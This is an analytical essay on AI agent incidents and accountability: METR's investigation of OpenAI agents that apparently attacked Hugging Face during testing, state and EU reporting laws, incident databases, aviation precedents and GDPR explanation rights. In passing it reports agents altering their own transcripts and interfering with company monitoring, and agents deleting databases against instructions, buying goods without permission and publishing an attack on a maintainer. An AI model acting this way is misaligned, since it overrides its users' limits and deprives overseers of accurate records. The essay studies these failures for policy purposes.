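The investigators got transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. When they asked for more data, OpenAI usually found some, though it sometimes took days. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and turned off safeguards that had been hindering their analysis. Hugging Face had run into similar safeguards in July but had no one to turn them off. METR called OpenAI "very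 forthcoming" and said the exercise set "an excellent precedent".

The praise is somewhat credible because METR also listed the investigation's limitations at length. But METR wanted OpenAI and other developers to invite it back, and it had admitted that this affected some of its decisions. The incident was also unusually hard to hide, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI's openness here is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that no one else knew about.

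OpenAI has also published reports on six more incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. These reports are better evidence that OpenAI is willing to disclose incidents, because these ones hadn't already made headlines, although OpenAI still decides which to include.

### Investigations that don't depend on an invitation

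METR had asked for much more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its proposal, published the day before its agreement with OpenAI. METR wants developers to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, an in-depth investigation of the most serious ones. The attack on Hugging Face was not unique, since METR had documented 44 incidents across several large developers in May.

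The researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, a developer would also retrain a model without part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, and their remit excluded the causes in training.

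METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. This seems sensible, as long as the narrower investigation doesn't replace the full one. But the proposal doesn't solve the problem in METR's footnote. Investigators have a reason to be polite if the developer can decide whether to invite them. A law that gave investigators access after a serious incident would help, and so would a rule that someone other than the developer chooses them.

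Investigators also need employees who feel free to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

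An outsider can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company is entitled to protect sensitive information, and it has good reasons not to publish an employee's disciplinary file. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, employees may be more cautious the next time they speak to an investigator. OpenAI could reduce this effect by writing down what its staff may tell METR and showing METR the document.

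### California and the European Commission

State officials were less willing to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and on 30 September subpoenaed the company for information.

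California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. The state has yet to prove any of this in court. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

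An allegation reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) bears directly on that claim of transparency. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the others may have been minor, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. But if the figures are right, OpenAI was evidently able to count the incidents, so no technical problem kept the public from knowing the total.

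The lawsuit could make developers either more or less open. The state has used OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to interfere with its monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer's lawyers might conclude that it should publish less. But a company that tells the public about 27 incidents and the state about 80 lets the state argue that it misled people, which it could have avoided by publishing the larger number.

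The fines alone may not change much. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, about what METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth. The total could be much larger if a court counted violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. Those demands would probably worry the company more.

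The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, but some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. If they are right, the Commission may have little power to demand records of an attack that began in a test, even though the agents attacked a real company.

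## Incident reports to regulators and public databases

California could subpoena OpenAI, but the bakery can't subpoena anyone unless it sues. As of December 2026, no law requires the café chain or the developer to report what the agent did, and the bakery couldn't read such a report if one existed. The reporting laws cover much bigger harms or particular kinds of AI system, several of them haven't taken effect, and the reports go to officials who mostly have to keep them confidential.

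### Europe's postponed logging rules

The EU's AI Act contains rules that would help someone in the bakery's position. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they run. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) and its deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, compared with the 30 days for which Anthropic kept business customers' data by default in 2025. But Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, memory or written reasoning. It requires logs that help people spot risks and monitor the system, and a company could probably meet that requirement with a log that contains fairly little detail.

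High-risk systems include those that companies use for hiring or credit scoring, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The rules could cover an agent that rejected one of the bakers for a job, but not the one that cancelled the bakery's contract, because choosing a bread supplier isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

The logging rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

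Article 73 of the EU AI Act deals with serious incidents. The definition covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that several of these terms are vague. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, after the Act's August deadline for the guidance.

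A provider normally has 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of an incident, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule would help an expert rerun an agent's incident.

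Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants in 2026 might therefore never have to report an incident under Article 73, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Agents change often, so there may be many disputes about which changes count as significant.

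### The models underneath

A separate part of the AI Act already applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these developers to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

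Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Reports under the code should contain much more detail than the American laws require. They should describe the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that contributed to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. Developers should also analyse the root cause. A complete report would give the AI Office much of what the bakery's expert wanted.

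The Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure lawyers a little, but the facts in the report could be just as damaging if they came out in court.

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers over most systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, such as an agent that OpenAI sells under its own name. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, demand explanations and order it to preserve data. If the company resists, they can penalize it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. They can act on a complaint, so a harmed person could prompt an inquiry.

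A person who complains may still learn very little. Officials can use the information they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which probably don't include the person's claim for damages. Under Article 78, they must also protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A company facing a possible penalty can see the Office's file, with some exceptions, but the amendments don't give complainants the same right. The Office must publish its final decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, and these may be the only account many complainants get.

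### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The café chain and a typical agent platform have no duties under it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
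- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from certain events such as an AI cyberattack.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

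An agent that cost each bakery $40,000 would have to harm more than 25,000 bakeries in a single incident to pass $1 billion in losses. Even then, the incident might not count, because lost profits may not be lost property and cancelling a contract isn't a cyberattack.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably have to fit the fourth category. The agents altered some of their transcripts, but OpenAI could argue that they weren't trying to deceive the company, or that their behaviour didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer first judges whether an incident qualifies, so officials may never hear about the ones it rules out. SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report few or none of the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint.

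A developer that does report an incident has 15 days to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a prompt, a log or a cause. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. Given Cruise's omissions, making amendments optional looks like a mistake. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer could leave an honest first report uncorrected after learning it was wrong.

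Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's.

People outside government will see little of these reports. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and officials who pass them to legislators may redact what companies call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may be unable to tell whether several incidents involved the same company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences a report will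 have, and the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting a problem, which matters for organisations like METR that rely on developers for access.

New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including the four items required in a report. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours can start before a developer has confirmed the incident, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by delaying the internal investigation.

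Under the RAISE Act, developers in New York will face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that harmed people can't sue under the act. But the new state office that receives incident reports can make rules requiring more information after an incident. It could ask for decision traces this way without new legislation.

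| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Logging rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028; incident rule formally applies but probably binds nobody yet | Voluntary way to meet a duty already in force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Nearly the same as California |
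| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Content | Incident report, then an investigation with a risk assessment and corrective action | Events, inputs, outputs, failed safeguards and root cause | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any internal use | The same four items |
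| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Records to keep | Logs, for at least six months | Incident documentation, for at least five years | Unredacted copies of published safety documents, for five years | The same as California |
| Secrecy | Article 78 protects trade secrets and confidential business information | Article 78 also applies | Exempt from public-records requests; annual summary omits trade secrets | The same approach |
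| What the harmed person receives | No copy; can complain to an authority | No copy | No copy; can file a report | No copy; can file a report |

Congress may override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would give AI companies a duty of care. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by executive order.

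If Congress overrode the reporting rules, harmed people would lose little information directly, since they don't receive the reports. But they could be hurt indirectly, because a state attorney general who never hears of an incident is unlikely to investigate it.

### What the public databases hold

Since official reports are confidential, the bakery's owner might search a public database for similar cases. The AI Incident Database, probably the best known, began in 2020 and passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Each entry has a title, a date, a short description, the reports, and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

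AIAAIC, a volunteer project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019, has well over 1,000 entries. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so it may include a disputed system that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Its spreadsheet has included a column for transparency problems, which makes it more useful than most databases for finding cases where a company wouldn't explain itself.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to scan news from around the world, pick out articles about harms or hazards, and group those that seem to describe the same event. It has collected many thousands of events, more than a few editors could find, but the software can misread an article or count one event twice. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria to make different countries' reports easier to compare.

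None of the three databases has a standard field for a system prompt, a memory file or a tool log. An entry might still contain one if a news article included it, so what a database can hold depends on what became public. The table shows this for five incidents involving agents.

| Incident | Instructions | Memory | Actions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator buys eggs without permission, February 2025 | User's request | None | User's account and the charge | No raw text |
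| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | Parts of the user's chat | None | Screenshots | Agent's explanation afterwards |
| Amazon's Kiro deletes a cloud environment, December 2025 | None | None | Press accounts and Amazon's reply | None |
| An agent publishes an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | File of standing instructions | The same file, which the agent could edit | Public posts and code | No raw text |
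| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not the exact prompt | No full record | Hugging Face's timeline | Selected excerpts |

The first incident is a smaller version of the bakery's problem. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have asked for confirmation. Readers learned what Fowler wanted and paid, but not why the safeguard failed. The incident probably became public only because Fowler had a newspaper column.

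Shambaugh's case is unusual because he eventually saw some of the agent's instructions. He helps maintain Matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts, and had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. The person running it later came forward anonymously and shared its personality file, which encouraged it to be combative. That person was running the agent as an experiment and had no competitors to worry about. Shambaugh couldn't tell from the file alone how much it had influenced the post, but it gave him a better explanation than the bakery got.

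Researchers who work on the databases know about these gaps. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Pittaras and McGregor had earlier proposed that editors label technical causes as either "known" or "potential", since news reports often give only enough detail for an educated guess. These labels are a sensible way to handle poor evidence, but they can't replace the missing log. Ezell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents in particular.

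### What a rising count means

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reported 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before. This 55% increase doesn't establish that AI became more harmful, because the count also depends on how many incidents journalists report. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful incidents one year and journalists report 5% of them, giving the database 50 entries. The next year there are only 800, but journalists have become more interested and report 10%, so the database gets 80 entries, 60% more than before, even though the number of incidents fell by 20%.

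Readers also can't calculate an error rate from the databases, because nobody knows how many times agents did the same task without trouble. A company with a hundred entries may have a higher error rate than its competitors or may just have a hundred times as many customers. A famous company's mistake is also more newsworthy than an unknown company's, and the bakery's cancelled contract wouldn't make the news.

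The entries still show that a particular failure can happen. Replit's and Amazon's agents both had enough technical access to delete something important, and both did, Replit's against its user's explicit instructions. These cases are a warning to any company about to give its agent similar access. Even one well-documented case would help the bakery answer a claim that purchasing agents never misread their notes, though it would do less to prove that one did in June.

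### How aviation separates facts from blame

American aviation has two reporting systems, and AI laws draw more on the one that deals with minor problems. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

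Pilots have a good reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, though it may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also helps that the reports go to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots.

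The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates aviation accidents and can subpoena records and witnesses. Unlike METR at OpenAI, it doesn't need an invitation. It usually asks the airline and manufacturer to help because they understand the aircraft, but it excludes people who represent victims or insurers. Families might reasonably worry that this gives the companies early access to the evidence and a chance to influence the findings, though the board controls the investigation and publishes much of the factual material in a public docket.

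Congress has barred people from using the board's accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages. This lets investigators say what they think caused a crash without deciding who pays for it. Under the board's own rules, the bar applies to the report containing its conclusions, including the probable cause, but not to the investigators' factual reports, which a family can still use in court. The family's own expert has to explain the cause, but can rely on those factual reports to do so.

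The special treatment of cockpit recordings could suit raw chains of thought. The board can't release the audio, which can include private conversations and a crew's last words, but it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. If the transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, a court can let the two sides hear the recording under a protective order. Similarly, a developer could give the bakery a checked extract of its agent's reasoning and let a court decide whether an expert needed the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the board makes the transcript, while a developer would choose its own extract.

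SB 53 gives fatal incidents the kind of confidentiality that aviation reserves mostly for near misses. It doesn't create an investigator to establish and publish the facts, which is probably the most important omission from the American AI laws. An investigator with subpoena powers could compare the deployer's log with the developer's, as METR compared messages with transcripts, and neither company could limit the questions.

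Such an agency couldn't investigate every cancelled contract. The NTSB handles well over 1,000 US civil aviation accidents a year and examines many of the smaller ones only briefly. AI agents may make that many costly mistakes in an afternoon. The agency would have to concentrate on deaths, very large losses and groups of similar complaints, so it might look into the bakery's case only if many other suppliers had complained too.

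### Redacted crash reports

Since 2021, a NHTSA order has required companies in the US to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver-assistance systems, but companies can ask officials to hide the explanation. Cruise filed its incomplete reports under this order. NHTSA publishes the reports in a spreadsheet that lists the date, place, vehicle and injury severity, along with a written account of each crash.

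Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields in a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla did this routinely for years, including for crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin in 2025. The public record of one of these crashes might show that a Tesla had hit a fixed object, but a confidentiality notice replaced the written account.

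The public has generally been able to read Waymo's written accounts of its crashes, which typically describe where each vehicle was going and which one hit the other. Waymo has kept expanding despite this disclosure, so it is hard to believe that every such account contains something a competitor could use. A company with a poor record may lose more by publishing, but that would be because customers learned about the crashes.

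Tesla's argument for secrecy is stronger for the data as a whole than for individual crash descriptions. The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the hidden information, and Reuters reported in June 2025 that Tesla had asked the judge to keep it secret. Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its software and hardware worked. A rival might learn something from several hundred crashes sorted by software version. It would learn much less from one paragraph about a car reversing into a pole, which NHTSA could publish without the version number.

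Redaction also does less damage after a car crash than it would after an agent's mistake, because the injured person was there, the police may have written a report, and another driver may have recorded the crash. The bakery has only an email, so if a company redacted the account of what its agent did, there might be no other account.

NHTSA's data shares some of the databases' problems. The agency warns that companies learn about crashes in different ways. A company whose cars automatically send it data will hear about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it will report more and may look more dangerous. This gives companies a reason to collect less data, much as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts, unless the law also requires them to monitor their systems.

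### Paying for confidentiality

Confidentiality probably does bring in more reports. If the company in the earlier example reported openly, it would earn $0.5 million in trust, but its expected damages would rise by $4 million because the harmed person could see its records, and its competitors would gain information worth $0.8 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to pay the full penalty for not reporting, reporting openly would gain it only $1.5 million and cost it $4.8 million, so it would do better to pay the fine.

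If the report stays confidential, the company earns no trust from the public, but its competitors learn nothing and the harmed person's case gets no stronger. Even a 10% chance of the fine, an expected loss of $0.1 million, should then be enough to make it report. If the report were public and the company had a 50% chance of being caught for not reporting, the penalty would have to exceed $8.6 million to make it report, nearly three times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

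Officials can use a confidential report to warn other companies or demand repairs, which may prevent many more injuries than explaining the incident to one person would. That is a strong argument for some secrecy. But secrecy disadvantages the harmed person, who can't use the report, and this is partly why a confidential report costs the company less. Secrecy seems hardest to justify when someone has died, and easiest when an engineer reports a mistake that someone caught in time.

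The argument is also weaker for mandatory reports than for voluntary ones. A pilot who has made a harmless mistake can stay silent, so the FAA has to offer something in return for a report. A developer that must report by law already has a reason to do so, and lawmakers can increase the penalty if that reason is too weak. Penalties alone aren't enough, though, because a developer with good lawyers has some freedom to decide whether an incident qualifies and how much to put in a "short and plain statement".

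Lawmakers could give the regulator and the harmed person different documents. The regulator would receive the company's candid analysis, including its guesses about the cause and its plans for repairs, and keep it confidential. The harmed person would receive the records of their own case, with other people's information removed. Aviation has a similar distinction between investigators' facts and the board's conclusions, and Schwarcz and colleagues proposed something close to it for data breaches. Companies would still report less than if everything stayed confidential, since the records could help someone sue them, but probably more than if their analysis were also public.

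Every US state requires companies to notify people directly when certain personal data about them has leaked, whether or not they are customers. A similar rule for agents could require a deployer to tell the bakery that software cancelled its contract, which record the software relied on, and how to get that record corrected. If the rule covered only mistakes, the café chain would have to discover its agent's mistake before sending a notice, so the rule would work better if it required a notice whenever an agent ended a contract. Breach notices are often vague, so lawmakers would also need to require notices to quote the record.

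## Rights to an explanation of an automated decision

Laws in the EU and parts of the United States already let some people demand something like that notice. They require companies to explain certain automated decisions, and a person can use them by writing a letter, without suing for damages. They mostly protect individuals, so they do little for a company with nine employees but would do more for someone self-employed. Suppose the café chain is in Vienna and its agent has dropped a baker who works alone and trades under her own name.

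### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The Vienna baker's main rights come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for her or affects her about as seriously. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or her consent must still let her contest the decision and have a person look at it. For decisions of this kind, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

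Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses that word only in a recital. It was also unclear which company had to explain the decision when one calculated a score and another acted on it. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how its method worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

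In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Agents create the same problem because several companies usually contribute to what they do. If an outside service rated the café chain's suppliers and the agent dropped every supplier that scored below 50, the service would probably owe the baker an explanation. The ruling is less likely to apply to the model's developer, which runs the model for the chain but doesn't rate suppliers itself.

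### Drivers and the human reviewer

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software recommends. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled on this tactic in April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said employees had reviewed the flagged accounts, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

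The companies also argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. A lower court mostly sided with the companies in 2021, but the drivers won on appeal. The appeal court found it disproportionate to refuse any explanation on these grounds to drivers who had lost their work. Ola had to explain, among other things, how it calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the ruling.

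In the Vienna case, the manager asked the agent to end contracts with unreliable suppliers but never considered the baker's case, so the agent probably made the decision alone. If the agent had shown the manager three names and a button marked "approve", the chain would argue that a person had decided. By the Amsterdam court's reasoning, that should depend on whether the manager looked at the evidence and could realistically have disagreed. The baker would have trouble finding out, because the chain holds the record of how long the manager spent on the decision.

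### A €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

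In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled the argument over Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, holding that it gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must tell the person which of their data it used, and describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach the result. If the actual result differed from the one it told the complainant, CK, about, it must explain the difference. It must explain all this concisely and in plain language, and it can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

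An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive information including the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It suggested that the company might instead tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

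An expert can produce that kind of explanation for an agent by running it again. In the earlier example, the agent cancelled the contract in 81 of 100 runs with the false note and in 6 of 100 with the original wording. The café chain could report this in one sentence without anyone understanding the model's activations. Asking the model for a reason and forwarding its answer would be much riskier, because the chain has to describe what actually happened and a model's account of itself may be wrong.

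A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. CK had reason to doubt what she was told only because it contradicted the decision. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation may never question it.

The Court also set out what happens when a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret:

1. The company must give the material to the data-protection authority or the court dealing with the case. It can't decide for itself that the secret outweighs the person's rights.
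2. The authority or court examines the material and weighs the two sides' interests in that particular case.
3. It decides how much the person may see, which could be all of the material or only part of it. Secrecy isn't a reason to refuse the person all information.

Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't decide the outcome of every case in advance. Companies can use the same procedure when an explanation would reveal other people's data, so the café chain couldn't reject the baker's request just because its files mention other suppliers.

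This is a big improvement on the position of the American bakery, which would have had to spend about $38,000 to test the chain's claim of secrecy, because complaining to a data-protection authority is normally free. It also resembles the approach of Cofone and Strandburg, who want different audiences to see different amounts of information. But it can be very slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and in February 2025 judges were still working out what the company had to tell CK about a €10 contract.

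### What people get when they ask

Regulators have started to punish companies for poor explanations. In September 2025, Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and the company hadn't properly explained why when they asked. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has introduced a simpler score based on 12 criteria that people can look up. It may have had several reasons, but the change suggests that a secret formula wasn't essential to its business.

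Most requests never reach a regulator. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann asked the companies behind 225 mobile apps for copies of personal data in three rounds between 2015 and 2019 (*How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, 2020). The companies fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests, depending on the round. Another 19% to 26% of the companies couldn't be reached or never replied, and 7% to 13% of the responses contained misleading statements. The results got worse between the time the GDPR took effect and the end of the study.

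The study is old, and some companies have since built tools that let people download their data. But it tested requests for copies of data, which are easier to meet than requests for an explanation. A company can copy a file without understanding it, but someone has to work out why an agent cancelled a contract before the company can explain it. More recently, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, which draws on experts in ten EU countries, found that authorities widely underenforce data rights at work.

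### The AI Act's version

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, so a deployer can't avoid it by having an employee approve the system's output.

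The article has no trade-secret exception of its own, though restrictions in other EU or national laws override it. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It formally took effect in August 2026 but, like the duty to report incidents, depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk. It will therefore probably help no one before December 2027, and even then it won't help the Vienna baker, because choosing a supplier isn't a high-risk use. Article 26(11) contains a related duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them. The deal described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* set fixed dates for that duty too.

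### Changes to the GDPR

The amendments that postponed the AI rules were one half of the Digital Omnibus. The other half, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR but has not yet become law. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were expected to agree on a position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*). The governments reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

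The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft that governments considered in June, would not change Article 15 of the GDPR. It would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to the same idea in the Commission's proposal because automated decisions could become the default for jobs and credit. The person affected would still be able to contest the decision and ask for an explanation.

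A change to Article 12 could hurt her more. Companies can already refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive. The Commission proposed letting them also refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The June draft would instead require the company to show that the person had abusive intent. Its examples of abuse include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and making one in order to adversely affect court proceedings.

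The baker may well want the records for a lawsuit, but at present she doesn't have to give a reason for requesting them. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a patient who suspected a dentist of mistakes could have a free copy of the medical records, even to help him sue. Trying to win a case isn't obviously the same as harming the proceedings, but the café chain's lawyers could use the new wording to delay their answer.

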